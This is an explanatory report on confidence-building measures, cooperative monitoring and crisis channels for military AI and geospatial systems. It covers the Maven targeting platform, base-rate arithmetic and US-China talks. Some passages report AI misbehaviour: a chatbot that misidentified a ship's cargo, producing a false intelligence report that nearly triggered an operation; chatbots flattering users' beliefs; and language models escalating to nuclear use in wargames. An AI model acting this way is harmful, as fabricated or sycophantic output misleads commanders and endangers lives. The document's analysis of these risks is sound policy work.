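# Confidence-building measures and cooperative monitoring for military AI and geospatial systems

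## What confidence-building and cooperative monitoring are, and which systems they would cover

A confidence-building measure (CBM) is a step, usually voluntary, by which a state makes its military activity easier for other states to understand, or exchanges warnings with them, without giving up any weapons. The standard example is announcing a large exercise before the troops move. The United States and the Soviet Union began to adopt such measures after the Cuban Missile Crisis of 1962, and the idea entered diplomatic language at the Helsinki conference on European security in 1975. Researchers and some governments now want to extend it to military artificial intelligence and to geospatial systems, which collect or analyse data tied to places on the Earth, such as satellite pictures, radar images, ship tracks and maps. Armed forces increasingly use these systems to monitor each other, and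 an error in one could persuade a government that an attack has begun when none has.

Stronger instruments are currently scarce. *Lessons from the EU on Confidence-Building Measures Around Artificial Intelligence* (Romansky, 2025) describes a deadlock in the global talks on governing military AI, and New START, the last treaty that capped US and Russian strategic nuclear forces, expired in February 2026. The United States and China did agree in September 2026 to hold a dialogue on "super intelligence" and to open a channel for incidents. War on the Rocks (2026), an online journal of military affairs, classes that agreement as confidence-building, not arms control, because it restrains neither country's AI development and provides no means of verification or enforcement.

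### One exercise, four arrangements

Suppose two rival states share a border, and the northern one plans an exercise with 20,000 troops and a few hundred drones. If it tells its neighbour the dates, place and numbers in advance, it has carried out a confidence-building measure (CBM) and given up only surprise. The southern state can then tell the columns on its satellite pictures from an invasion force, or at least has a reason to wait before it mobilises.

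Suppose the two also agree that neither will exercise with more than 15,000 troops near the border. That is arms control, which sets agreed limits on weapons or forces. Cheating does more harm here, because a false notification only deprives a state of some information, whereas a state that keeps to a cap while its rival ignores it is weaker if attacked. *AI and International Stability* (2021), a study from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS) in Washington, raises the same worry about a code of conduct for military AI. A country that cut its investments because it trusted the code could be left exposed.

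Writers on the subject do not clearly separate CBMs from arms control. CNAS defines arms control as agreements to forgo developing, fielding or using certain weapons, but its four categories of CBM, taken from the scholar Marie-France Desjardins, are information-sharing, "rules of the road", inspections and limits on military operations. On that list, the 15,000-troop cap would count as a CBM. Negotiators can use the term loosely as long as they all know which promises would leave a state exposed if the other side broke them.

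Verification means judging from evidence whether a state keeps a commitment. Southern officers supply some of that evidence by walking through the exercise area and counting vehicles. The southern state's satellites also supply evidence. Arms controllers call them national technical means, which are remote sensors a state uses to observe another state without its help. The southern government makes the judgement later, in its capital, and needs a commitment to judge against. Without the cap, the officers could still check whether the notification was true, but an exercise with 22,000 troops would not break any limit.

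The two states could also put cameras and ground radars along the roads into the exercise area and receive the same feed. This is cooperative monitoring, which Sandia National Laboratories, a US nuclear weapons laboratory that has run a centre for the purpose, defines as obtaining and sharing agreed information among the parties to an agreement. Sandia's slide set *Cooperative Monitoring* (2008) adds two conditions: every party has equal access to the results, and the agreement sets out what happens when the sensors show an anomaly. If the road cameras count twice the announced number of trucks, the northern state already knows whom it must answer and how. The same sensors can help to verify a cap or back up a notification. Sandia treats them as a complement to national capabilities, and a state is very unlikely to give up its own satellites because it shares cameras with its rival.

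### Why enemies agree to such measures

Rival states can agree to such measures. After 1962, the United States and the Soviet Union both accepted that they might one day fight, but, as CNAS describes it, both wanted any war to result from a decision rather than an accident or a misunderstanding. They set up a hotline in 1963 and signed an agreement on incidents at sea in 1972.

The same argument applies to AI. The United States and China each want to win what they regard as a race, but neither wants an AI system to set off a war by accident, according to War on the Rocks. A Chinese position paper of 2021 listed "strategic miscalculation" among the dangers of military AI. CBMs do, however, depend on interests that are actually shared. They have achieved little in cyberspace, where the major powers lack clearly shared interests and have not agreed even on basic definitions, according to CNAS.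 Puscas (2022), in *Confidence-Building Measures for Artificial Intelligence*, a framing paper for the UN's disarmament research institute, notes that the voluntary nature of CBMs has weakened implementation and made checking harder, but has at times been the reason states joined at all.

### Accident, inadvertence and attack

RAND's *Dangerous Thresholds*, a monograph for the US Air Force on how conflicts grow, provides terms for describing which wars such measures could prevent. It defines escalation as an increase in the intensity or scope of a conflict that crosses a threshold at least one participant considers significant. Participants can disagree about what counts as a threshold. In Bosnia in 1995, for example, NATO planners chose cruise missiles for one air-defence target for purely practical reasons, but Serbian leaders saw the choice as a major escalation.

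*Accidental escalation* starts with an event that nobody in command intended. For example, a drone from the northern exercise might lose its navigation signal, cross the border and crash into a southern barracks. RAND gives the historical example of the night of 24 August 1940, when a small force of German bombers hit London by mistake. Britain raided Berlin the next night, which contributed to the German decision to begin the Blitz.

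*Inadvertent escalation* occurs when a state acts deliberately but fails to foresee the effect on the other side. For example, the northern army might jam radars along the border for practice, unaware that southern doctrine treats blinded radars as the start of an attack. In 1950 the United States sent UN forces deep into North Korea and dismissed the possibility that China would intervene. China had tried to signal that it would, but too subtly, and did not realise that the United States had missed the signal.

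In *deliberate escalation*, a government chooses to escalate, as when the exercise is a cover and the troops keep driving south. RAND treats this as a problem for deterrence, which means convincing the other side that escalating will leave it worse off. Deterrence does not prevent accidents, and it cannot work on leaders who do not know that they are about to cross a threshold. Those leaders first need information, which CBMs supply. CBMs therefore suit accidental and inadvertent escalation but offer little against a government that has decided to attack. They may still help a little in that case, because once both states routinely announce their exercises, an unannounced one stands out, and War on the Rocks counts such departures from expected behaviour as possible early warning.

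AI complicates these categories. A leader who orders a strike because of a false report that the enemy has attacked escalates on purpose, but the cause resembles an accident, and RAND classifies this case as a mixture. Analysts call the decision a miscalculation, meaning a choice to use or threaten force based on a false belief about the other side's actions, intentions or capabilities. Most of the concern about AI in intelligence and early warning is about miscalculation. One example is the false AI-generated report that, according to War on the Rocks, nearly led to a US-Chinese war in the spring of 2026.

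A serious objection to building policy on these risks is that few wars in history have broken out without authorisation from policymakers, as CNAS (2024) points out. The objection is strongest against the idea that machines or junior officers might start a war by themselves. It is weaker against inadvertent escalation in RAND's sense, because governments authorised every important step in Korea in 1950 and Washington still got a war with China that it had not expected. Accidents can also worsen a war already under way, as the stray bombs that fell on London in 1940 did. CBMs can therefore realistically aim to reduce the number of decisions that governments authorise because they have misread the situation. RAND also warns that a state that works visibly to avoid unintended escalation may signal that it fears a fight, and so tempt a rival to push harder.

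### From the sensor to the target list

The wrong picture can form at several points in a chain that begins with a signal. A satellite photographs the northern exercise area in daylight. A synthetic aperture radar, which builds an image from radio echoes, covers it at night and through cloud, and receivers pick up the identity and position that ships broadcast by radio. Together they collect far more data than people can review. In 2022 the chief technology officer of Maxar, a satellite company, estimated that a single analyst would need 85 years to review one day of its imagery.

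Software therefore examines the images first. Detection models, trained on labelled images, mark objects and classify them. Maxar (2025) describes a contract to identify aircraft, ships, ground vehicles and railcars for the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency (NGA), the US agency for imagery and maps, and to help the agency count them at chosen sites. Other software compares images over time. The Washington Times (2026) reports that the company, now called Vantor, has a later NGA contract for this work and says its program can detect changes to buildings, roads and vegetation, and even disturbed ground.

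Next, data fusion software matches detections from different sensors to the same object or unit, so that a radar echo, a photograph and an intercepted radio call become one entry on a map. The chain ends in either a report to an analyst, for example that an armoured unit has left its base, or a decision-support system that also proposes assessments, targets or courses of action. The commander who reads the result sees a labelled symbol that is several processing steps removed from the original sensor data.

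The US military's Maven Smart System (MSS) combines nearly all of these steps in one software platform. The Pentagon founded Project Maven in 2017 to help analysts search drone footage. Google worked on it early but withdrew in 2018 after staff protests, and the data company Palantir became the main contractor. "Maven" still refers to the whole program, including its image-recognition models, while MSS is the platform soldiers use. The fullest public description is *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS) in Washington. In 2024, the version at US Central Command, which covers the Middle East, drew on 179 data sources. Computer-vision models find possible targets in live drone or satellite video and mark each with a yellow box on the user's screen. A human can confirm or reject the label. The user then selects a target,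 compares the aircraft or other units that could strike it by time, distance and fuel, orders the strike and watches the result, all in the same interface.

Since late 2024, the platform has also had access to Claude, Anthropic's large language model, which lets users ask questions in ordinary language. A former Maven technology chief said that such models can search thousands of detections for patterns over time. In September 2026, the Pentagon's head of AI said that MSS had replaced "six, eight, ten" older systems, according to *Maven is becoming the Pentagon's everything app* (Croxton, 2026).

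US forces first used MSS in a large war during the campaign against Iran that began on 28 February 2026. *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026) cites CSIS's account that MSS helped US forces strike more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, and a White House count of more than 13,000 targets in the first 38 days. Senior officials confirmed that the system helped to identify top-priority targets and choose weapons. *US used AI-powered system to identify targets in Iran* (News, 2026) relays a more detailed claim from unnamed *Washington Post* sources that MSS with Claude proposed hundreds of targets during the planning, gave their coordinates and ranked them.

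The quality of the system's judgements is much less clear than its speed. The Pentagon and Palantir declined to comment on its performance in the war, according to Newsmax's *AI at War* (2026). CSIS holds that MSS can speed up targeting without loss of rigour, but the evidence it cites concerns speed and staffing. In exercises in 2023 and 2024, a targeting cell of about 20 people matched one that had needed more than 2,000 in the 2003 Iraq war. *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026), an investigation for the casualty-monitoring group Airwars, found no evidence that early military AI reduced civilian harm in Somalia. A rival state trying to estimate how often such a system is wrong would find almost nothing to go on in the public record.

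### Model, carrier and procedure

"A measure on military AI" is too vague to negotiate. AI is a general-purpose technology, which CNAS compares to the computer or the internal combustion engine, and inspectors can't count it as they can missiles. A proposal has to specify whether it covers the AI model, the weapon or sensor that carries it, or the military procedure around it.

The model is the part that changes fastest. In February 2026, after Anthropic refused to drop its restrictions on mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons, President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Claude within six months, and the Pentagon turned to other suppliers. If Washington had told Beijing which language model MSS used, it would have had to revise that declaration within the year, even if the satellites, the missiles and the rules for approving a strike had stayed the same. Standards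 for testing models would remain useful longer than a list of model names.

Carriers are easier to observe. The southern state can count drones on a runway, and the two sides can agree to mark them or to keep them out of certain areas. But identical drones can run different software, and a decision-support system has no carrier in this sense. MSS, for example, runs on classified networks and connects sensors and strike units that existed before it.

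Procedure covers who checks a detection, how long they have, and who keeps the underlying data current. On the first day of the Iran campaign, a US cruise missile hit a girls' elementary school in Minab and killed more than 170 people, most of them children. US intelligence maps still showed the site as part of a military base, according to a preliminary Central Command assessment that Klare describes, and the school went onto an AI-generated target list without adequate human supervision. Officials told the *New York Times* that human error was a more likely cause than new technology, and Klare considers AI's role unclear. If the preliminary assessment is right, a rule on updating maps and reviewing targets could have made a difference, but a better image-recognition model might not have. The 2024 understanding between the United States and China that humans should keep control over the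 decision to use nuclear weapons is also a promise about procedure, and it does not mention specific AI models or missiles.

How much a software fault matters depends on the platform running the model and who is responsible for it. Puscas contrasts a mistake in mission planning, which need not raise tension between the parties, with a drone that strays into a neighbour's airspace during a crisis. This is a reason for the two states in the example to start with the drones nearest the border and the officers who would have to explain an incursion.

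## How AI and geospatial systems can cause miscalculation

An error in a map or an AI model endangers other states only if it gets through every later step, including human review. In the spring of 2026, one such error apparently brought the US military within a short time of an operation against a Chinese ship.

### The Chinese ship

During the US war with Iran, the US military received an intelligence report that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying components of a nuclear weapons programme. Lillis and Cohen (2026) revealed the episode in *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report*, published by CNN on 18 September.

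An analyst at Special Operations Command was working with intelligence about the ship's cargo manifest from the command's Pacific branch in Hawaii. According to Ynetnews' *AI error nearly led US to seize Chinese ship*, which summarizes the CNN story, the analyst entered this material into a chatbot. The chatbot combined open sources with classified signals intelligence (intercepted communications and other emissions) and misidentified the cargo. The analyst then used AI again to format the result as a standard intelligence report, and circulated it. The military prepared to intercept the ship. Shortly before the operation was to begin, officials examined the report more closely, discovered how the analyst had produced it, and called off the operation.

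This account comes from sources CNN did not name. According to Israel National News' *AI-generated false report nearly triggered US military action against Chinese ship*, four of them told the network that the military moved to intercept the ship, two said armed personnel were preparing to board it, and two said aircraft were already in the air. The Pentagon and Special Operations Command Pacific did not respond to CNN. Three Democratic senators, Mark Warner, Jack Reed and Chris Coons, have asked inspectors general, the government's internal watchdogs, to investigate. But their letter cites the public reports, and Gulf News' *3 US Senators seek probe of US military AI failures* notes that the material they released does not independently establish what happened.

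CNN could not determine what the cargo was, or whether the chatbot was a commercial product or a government tool. TechRadar's *'It almost started a war'* notes that there is also no public information on which checks the report passed before it reached the people planning the operation, or on whether the analyst knew that the chatbot had misread the evidence. The retellings differ on who found the mistake. Most credit officials who took a second look, but The Jerusalem Post's *US nearly launches military operation over AI-generated information* credits a special operations analyst, probably because of a slip in paraphrasing CNN. If the analyst did find it, that would matter, because a review that catches errors is a better safeguard than an author who happens to have second thoughts.

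The nature of the error is also uncertain. Press accounts call it a hallucination, the usual term for AI output that sounds credible but is false. If the chatbot invented an item that was not on the manifest, anyone with the manifest could have caught the error. If it mistook a real item, such as a high-strength tube, for a nuclear component, correcting the error required an engineer. American analysts made this second kind of error without AI in 2002, when they mistook Iraq's aluminium tubes for nuclear components.

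One source told CNN that the report "almost started a war". That is an opinion about what China would have done, and a similar case in 1993 ended peacefully. US intelligence believed then that the *Yinhe*, a Chinese container ship, was taking ingredients for chemical weapons to Iran. The US Navy shadowed the ship for weeks, until China accepted an inspection in the Saudi port of Dammam with American experts present. The inspectors found no such chemicals. Human analysts could therefore make this mistake about a Chinese ship without AI. The chatbot seems to have reduced the work needed to make it and made the result look finished. The 2026 case also differed because a war was under way and the plan was to board the ship first, rather than wait for China to accept an inspection.

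### Old maps and false positions

Even when a sensor works perfectly, an error can arise when someone matches its image to a record of what stands at that location. The strike on the school in Minab may be an example. Military Times cites CNN's sources as saying that the outdated data behind the target coordinates came from the Defense Intelligence Agency. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* refers to a missed note that identified one target as a school. If both accounts are right, the correct information was somewhere in the system but never reached the target list.

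The senators' letter points to reports about an AI targeting platform, while *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026) cites former military officials and people familiar with the campaign who hold humans responsible. These views are compatible, because humans failed to update the record, and software that turns records into hundreds of targets will pass on every outdated entry unless someone checks. Jack Shanahan, the retired general who first led Project Maven, told the *Los Angeles Times* that a command has no excuse for failing to verify its intelligence. He also said the targeting career field had withered so much during two decades of counterterrorism that in 2017 he could barely find people for the posts. When Military Times reported on the inquiries, officials had not said whether a human verified the Minab target.

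The Minab strike hit a country already at war with the United States, but outdated maps can also cause a crisis between powers at peace. On 7 May 1999, during NATO's air campaign against Yugoslavia, a US bomber struck the Chinese embassy in Belgrade and killed three Chinese journalists. The CIA had meant to hit a Yugoslav arms agency nearby, but its maps predated the embassy's move to the site, and the databases that should have flagged a diplomatic building were also out of date. The US government apologised and explained the error, but the Chinese government did not accept that a military with such good satellites could make such a crude mistake, and crowds attacked the US embassy in Beijing. A state known for excellent sensors will find it harder to persuade others that it made an honest error, and AI is likely to add to that reputation.

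An adversary or a prankster can also falsify observations. In June 2021, AIS, the system ships use to broadcast their positions by radio, showed two NATO warships, HMS *Defender* and HNLMS *Evertsen*, sailing from Odesa to within about two nautical miles of the Russian naval base at Sevastopol. The naval analyst H I Sutton reported in USNI News that live webcams showed both ships still tied up in Odesa. Anyone who had only the radio tracks would have seen what looked like a serious provocation. Fabricated satellite images could create the same false impression.

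### Rare targets and false alarms

Software must then identify the object, and its accuracy depends heavily on conditions. In one of the few public measurements, reported by Katrina Manson of Bloomberg in 2024, soldiers of the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps correctly identified a tank 84% of the time, compared with about 60% for Maven's algorithms. The algorithms' accuracy fell below 30% in snow. Newer models have probably improved, but similar drops are likely to persist in some form, since a crisis may well begin in weather, terrain or camouflage that the training images did not cover.

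Older automated systems have also made lethal classification errors. In March 2003 a US Patriot battery in Kuwait shot down a British Tornado returning from Iraq, killing both crew members. The system had classified the jet as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars. According to the British inquiry, the battery's crew had about a minute to decide whether to fire.

Even a very good classifier produces mostly false alarms when it looks for something rare. Suppose that one ship in 10,000 carries illicit cargo, and that a detector flags 95% of those ships but also 1% of the rest. Among a million ships, 100 carry illicit cargo, and the detector flags 95 of them. It also flags 9,999 of the other 999,900. Only 95 of the 10,094 flagged ships, about 0.9%, carry illicit cargo. An officer who hears that the detector "catches 95%" might conclude that a flagged ship is 95% certain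 to carry illicit cargo, which would overstate the probability by a factor of about 100.

The general formula is Bayes' rule. If $p$ is the share of ships that are guilty, $s$ the share of guilty ships that the detector flags, and $f$ the share of innocent ships that it flags by mistake, then

$$P(\text{guilty} \mid \text{flagged}) = \frac{sp}{sp + f(1-p)}$$

Changing one assumption at a time shows which improvements are worth paying for.

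| Change to the example | Ships flagged per million | Flagged ships that are guilty |
|---|---|---|
| No change | 10,094 | 0.9% |
| The detector catches every guilty ship | 10,099 | 1.0% |
| False alarms fall from 1% to 0.1% | 1,095 | 8.7% |
| A second, equally good and independent detector must agree | 190 | 47% |
| A second detector must agree, but it repeats 30% of the first one's false alarms | 3,090 | 2.9% |
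| One ship in ten is guilty, not one in 10,000 | 104,000 | 91% |

Detecting a larger share of guilty ships does little to make an alert more reliable. An independent second assessment helps a great deal, but one that uses the first detector's sources helps very little. Two chatbots reading the same faulty manifest, for example, would provide almost no check on each other.

In the last row, the same detector becomes highly reliable because there is good reason to suspect the ships it examines. In a war fought over Iran's nuclear programme, an analyst could reasonably think nuclear cargo more likely than usual. But the analyst has to guess how much more likely, and the detector's reliability depends far more on that guess than on the quality of the software. Fear raises the guess without adding any evidence. In quiet periods, by contrast, a crew that sees about 105 false flags for every true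 one learns to ignore them all.

None of these rates is known for the chatbot in the ship case. A general-purpose chatbot has no fixed task on which anyone could have measured its false alarms beforehand, so the user who asked it about the manifest could not have done this calculation.

### How a guess becomes a finding

Reports tend to leave out uncertainty as information moves up a hierarchy. In the earlier example, the southern state is watching its neighbour's exercise. An image model gives a 90% chance that some vehicles are tanks rather than trucks. If they are tanks, the fusion software gives an 80% chance that they belong to a certain armoured brigade. If they do, an analyst thinks it 70% likely that the brigade is moving to the border. The chance that all of this is true is 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.7, or about 50%. Each step was reasonable, but the general reads only that an armoured brigade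 is moving to the border.

Fusion can also count the same evidence twice. If a news site copies a claim from a ship-tracking service and the software treats the two as separate sources, a single error appears to be confirmed by both, much as in the fifth row of the table. The chatbot in the ship case combined open sources with signals intelligence. This would make sense if the two were independent, but nobody outside the US government knows whether they were.

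Language models make this worse because they write well. Analysts and commanders have long used form as a rough guide to quality, because a report in the correct format normally meant that a trained person had spent time on it. In the second use of AI in the ship case, the chatbot's conclusion arrived in the format that decision-makers were used to trusting, but without that work behind it. CNN's story changed in much the same way as other outlets passed it on. Its sources spoke of components of a nuclear weapons programme, but TechRadar's headline included the words "nuclear arms on board".

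Officials told CNN that different parts of the US military and intelligence community use different tools under inconsistent instructions, and that no single set of rules defines how staff must verify AI-generated information before acting on it. One source said that the ship was not an isolated case, according to The Indian Express' *How an AI chatbot’s false nuclear warning almost triggered US-China war*. This is weak evidence of how common such errors are, but the scale of use gives some idea. TechRadar reports that more than 1.3 million Pentagon personnel had used the department's GenAI.mil platform within about five months and had entered tens of millions of prompts. If one prompt in a million led to a false statement in a circulated report, there would be dozens of such reports.

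The Pentagon office that might write common rules was charged in 2022 with overseeing responsible use of AI. By February 2026 it had filled three of its ten authorised positions, according to a finding by the Government Accountability Office, Congress's auditor, reported in *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department's ambitions* (Oliverio, 2026).

### The person who decides

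Governments usually answer these worries by promising that a human will make the decision. How much this helps depends on that person's willingness to reject the machine's suggestions. Psychologists use the term *automation bias* for the tendency to accept an automated suggestion despite contrary evidence, and *algorithm aversion* for the reluctance to accept a suggestion because it came from a machine.

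Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn tested for automation bias and aversion to AI advice in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2024), an experiment with 9,000 adults in nine countries. Participants had to identify an aircraft as friendly or hostile. After giving a first answer, some saw a suggestion from either a human analyst or an AI system. The experimenters varied how thoroughly they said the analyst or system had been tested. Everyone could then change their answer, and the researchers measured who switched. People with the least knowledge of AI were slightly averse to its advice. Those with a little knowledge were the most prone to automation bias, and the effect levelled off among those who knew the most. The difficulty of the task and participants' self-confidence also affected how often they switched.

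The participants were members of the public, not officers, and their mistakes put no lives at risk. Trained crews might do better. But the Pentagon's January 2026 strategy aims to give AI tools to about three million people, many of whom will presumably have the same slight knowledge as the participants who did worst in the experiment. Veteran intelligence officials told CNN that younger analysts who grew up with the tools may trust them more readily, and that the technology adds to the pressure to publish quickly.

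Research on chatbots supports the same conclusion. Defense One (2026) describes work from the Wharton business school which found that people who use language models spend less and less time checking the results, and follow the model even when they know it is wrong, which the researchers call "cognitive surrender". A Princeton paper found that chatbots' habit of agreeing with their users gives people false confidence and hardens what they already believe. This habit could help turn an analyst's vague suspicion about a ship into a finding, although nobody has shown that this happened in the spring of 2026.

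Distrusting automated systems does not prevent miscalculation either, because people under pressure can misread correct data and make fatal errors. On 3 July 1988 the US cruiser *Vincennes* shot down Iran Air Flight 655 over the Persian Gulf and killed all 290 people on board. The ship's Aegis combat system had correctly recorded the airliner as climbing. Crew members, who were fighting Iranian gunboats at the time and expected an air attack, misread the data and reported that the airliner was descending towards them. About seven minutes passed between the airliner's take-off and the missile launch.

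The crews of the *Vincennes* and the Patriot battery both acted under time pressure, which AI can increase. US forces struck 1,000 targets on the first day of the Iran campaign, an average of one every 86 seconds. Many people worked in parallel and planners had prepared some of the list in advance, so the average doesn't measure how much thought each target got. If proposed targets multiply but the number of people checking them stays the same, each gets less scrutiny. A person familiar with US policy told CNN that there was "no real guidance" on how a human in the loop would prevent civilian casualties or attacks on friendly forces.

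A state's speed also puts pressure on its rival. If the southern government believes its neighbour can go from detection to strike in minutes, it has less time to ask whether a drone crossed the border by mistake and more reason to shoot first. This pressure is most extreme when a government receives a false warning of a missile attack.

### Language models in simulated crises

In *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), Kenneth Payne of King's College London had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of rival nuclear powers in 21 games totalling 329 turns. On each turn, a model assessed its opponent, sent a signal about its intentions and chose an action from a ladder that ran from surrender to all-out nuclear war. The signal did not have to match the action. Payne also built in accidents that made some actions more severe than the model had chosen. At least one side used tactical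 nuclear weapons in 95% of the games, and no model ever chose any of the several concessions on the ladder. GPT-5.2 was fairly restrained in open-ended games but escalated sharply when it faced a deadline, which counts against using such models to make decisions when time is short.

A similar tendency appeared in an earlier experiment that did not start with a nuclear stand-off. In *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (2024), Juan-Pablo Rivera and colleagues simulated eight imaginary countries over 14 turns. In each run, the same model played all eight countries, choosing from 27 possible actions. All five models tested escalated to some degree, in patterns that were hard to predict, and in a few runs a model launched nuclear weapons.

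These results are weak evidence of what a real command would do. No government is known to let a language model choose between war and peace, and the games had no staff officers, lawyers or allies who could object. The options offered also matter, because a model may treat the exercise as a strategy game if the prompt reads like one and lists nuclear strikes as ordinary moves. Twenty-one games are also a small sample, and developers have since released successors to all three models Payne tested. Max Lamparth and colleagues made a more useful comparison in *Human vs. Machine* (2024), in which 214 national-security experts and simulated teams of language models faced the same fictional US-Chinese crisis. The two groups broadly agreed, but the models could be more aggressive, and changes to the scenario significantly affected their choices.

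The simulations are most relevant to a more limited use, in which an officer asks a model for options and reads the first few. If the ranking of those options changes with a deadline or the wording of the question, the officer should know, and so should a rival who tries to infer intentions from the actions of the officer's side. Experiments comparing real staffs with and without a model's advice would provide much better evidence about the danger than more games between models.

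### When better sensing calms a crisis

More information can also make states safer. In the late 1950s many Americans believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead in long-range missiles, and US intelligence expected it to have hundreds within a few years. Pictures from the first Corona spy satellites, which began to return film in August 1960, helped to disprove that belief. By September 1961 the official US estimate was 10 to 25 Soviet launchers. President Lyndon Johnson said in 1967 that satellite photography had shown earlier American guesses to be far off, and that unwarranted fears had led the country to build things it did not need.

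AI could extend this benefit. A model that compares thousands of old images of a garrison can show that its tanks leave every October and later return, so this October's departure looks normal. If someone asks it to, AI can search for evidence against a hypothesis as fast as for evidence in favour. Faster analysis can also give leaders more time, if they use the minutes saved to check the intelligence rather than to act sooner. In the ship case, a closer look at the intelligence was enough to stop the operation, and a tool that traced each claim back to the manifest might have made that check routine.

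Analysts had months to study the Corona film, and they were trying to find out how many missiles existed, which photographs can show. In a crisis, they have less time and must also judge what a rival intends. Satellite images can show 20,000 troops near a border, but not the orders they have received. Adding sensors also means examining more objects, which produces more false alarms unless the error rate falls at least as fast. On balance, better sensing probably reduces false beliefs about what weapons and forces a rival has. Its effect on beliefs about what the rival is about to do depends much more on whether anyone checks those beliefs and whether there is a way to ask the rival.

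Each government must therefore fix several errors in the chain itself, and an agreement with a rival can at most encourage it to do so. Fixing other errors requires the rival's help, because only the rival knows what is on the ship or why the brigade has moved.

| Error | Measure that could catch it | Who has to act |
|---|---|---|
| Stale map data, as in Belgrade and possibly Minab | Dated lists of embassies, schools and other protected sites, exchanged and kept current; a check of each target's age and source | Both states for the lists; each state alone for the check |
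| False position or faked signal | Comparison with a different kind of sensor; a monitoring feed that both sides receive | Each state alone, or both |
| Misclassified vehicle, aircraft or ship | Advance notice of movements; agreed markings; rules for encounters | Both states |
| False alarm about something rare | Tests that report false-alarm rates; an independent second source; a question to the other side before acting | Each state alone for the tests; both for the question |
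| Invented or misread content in a report | Tracing each claim to its original source; a crisis channel; inspection by consent, as with the *Yinhe* | Each state alone for the tracing; both for the rest |
| Uncertainty lost between analyst and commander | Reports that state confidence and disclose the use of AI | Each state alone |
| Too much or too little trust in the machine | Training on known errors; a reviewer who judges the evidence before seeing the AI's answer | Each state alone |
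| Too little time to decide | A direct line between commands; agreed pauses before using force after an incident | Both states |

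## Crisis channels and warnings about AI incidents

A crisis channel is a standing arrangement that lets a government ask its rival what is happening when it sees signs of an attack, knowing whom to ask and expecting an answer in time. Either side can also use it to warn the other, without being asked, that it has made a mistake. The channel's designers have to decide who may send a message, what events trigger one, how the receiver can tell that it is genuine, and who must answer and by when. Officials will have to improvise anything the designers leave undecided, probably under time pressure.

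### The hotline and the risk reduction centres

During the Cuban Missile Crisis, a formal message between Moscow and Washington could take half a day to transmit and decode. In June 1963 the two governments agreed to set up a direct link. It used teleprinters rather than telephones, so both sides had an exact text and some time to think about it. The link was for the two heads of government to use "in time of emergency", which the agreement did not define. The two sides encrypted their messages with key tapes that they supplied to each other through their embassies, so a message that decoded properly almost certainly came from the other capital. Each government promised to deliver incoming messages promptly to its leader, but neither promised to reply. Operators exchanged test messages every hour so that they would notice faults even when there was no crisis.

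War on the Rocks lists the Arab-Israeli wars of 1967 and 1973 among the times Washington used the hotline to prevent miscalculation. On 8 June 1967 Israeli forces attacked the *Liberty*, a US intelligence ship off the Egyptian coast. President Johnson used the hotline to tell the Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, that American carrier aircraft were flying towards the ship only to investigate. The message arrived in time. It explained flights that Soviet forces would probably have seen anyway, and they could check it by watching where the aircraft went.

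In 1987 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to set up Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers in the US State Department and the Soviet Ministry of Defence, because heads of government cannot handle routine notices. Duty staff at the centers send and receive the notices that treaties require, such as those of missile launches, by deadlines set in the treaties and in fixed formats that leave little to interpret. Either side may also send other messages as a gesture of goodwill. The regular traffic keeps the staff in practice, which a line reserved for emergencies cannot do.

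In 2013 Washington and Moscow extended the system to cyber incidents at three levels. Computer emergency teams would exchange technical data about malicious software, the centres would carry urgent questions about incidents that might look like an attack, and a secure telephone line would connect a White House official with one at the Russian Security Council. President Obama used the hotline on 31 October 2016 to warn President Putin about election interference, according to War on the Rocks. That message accused Russia of an operation that Putin had little need to be told about. A state that has lost control of its own software has a harder task, because it must give its rival facts that the rival lacks and has good reason to doubt.

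### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

The United States and China are now trying to set up a channel for warnings about AI incidents. Their last official talks on AI had been in May 2024 (Xiao 2026, *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust*). Two years later, Trump and Xi agreed in Beijing to hold an intergovernmental dialogue on AI (Xinhua 2026, *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI*). On 20 September, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent proposed an alert system for AI incidents to Chinese officials in Manhattan. The two sides kept chip export controls out of the talks, and Beijing did not immediately say whether it accepted the proposal (Stanciuc 2026, *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China*).

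Within a week, both governments announced a deal in almost the same words. The White House wrote that the two countries had established a "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue", would hold the next exchange "by November 2026", and had agreed to establish "a bilateral communication channel for SI incidents", according to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026). The White House also announced that the leaders had agreed to use Trump's new term, but the Chinese text, quoted in ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), uses "AI" wherever the American text uses "SI". It also promises the exchange "in" November rather than "by" November. The difference in terms suggests that the two governments will need some time to agree on what counts as an incident.

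Bessent gave more detail in a speech in New York on 10 November. According to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026), he expected the two sides to exchange practices for testing advanced models before release, and described the dialogue as a way to "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems". Report's *США и Китай создают прямой канал связи по вопросам искусственного интеллекта* (2026) has a longer extract, in Russian translation, in which Bessent describes a direct line on which each country can quickly notify the other of serious incidents connected with its models. This most naturally means that each state reports on its own models. That would cover an American AI agent that breaks into a Chinese network, but perhaps not an American officer who acts on a chatbot's mistake.

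Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November. They pledged more cooperation on AI but announced no major breakthrough, according to The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row*. Bessent said the next day that the leaders had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions that use AI. The Chinese account was more general. Xinhua reported that Xi wanted the two countries to "ensure that AI remains under human control", according to Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026). Trump also announced "joint guardrails" but gave no details of their content or timing, according to KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026).

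The leaders' meeting does not seem to have counted as the exchange promised for November. UDN's *中美人工智慧對話 登場*, a Taiwanese report, gave the date of that exchange as 27 November, and on 24 November Caixin's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026) still described it as scheduled for that month. There seem to have been no reports since then that it took place or settled anything, so the AI channel is still mostly a plan.

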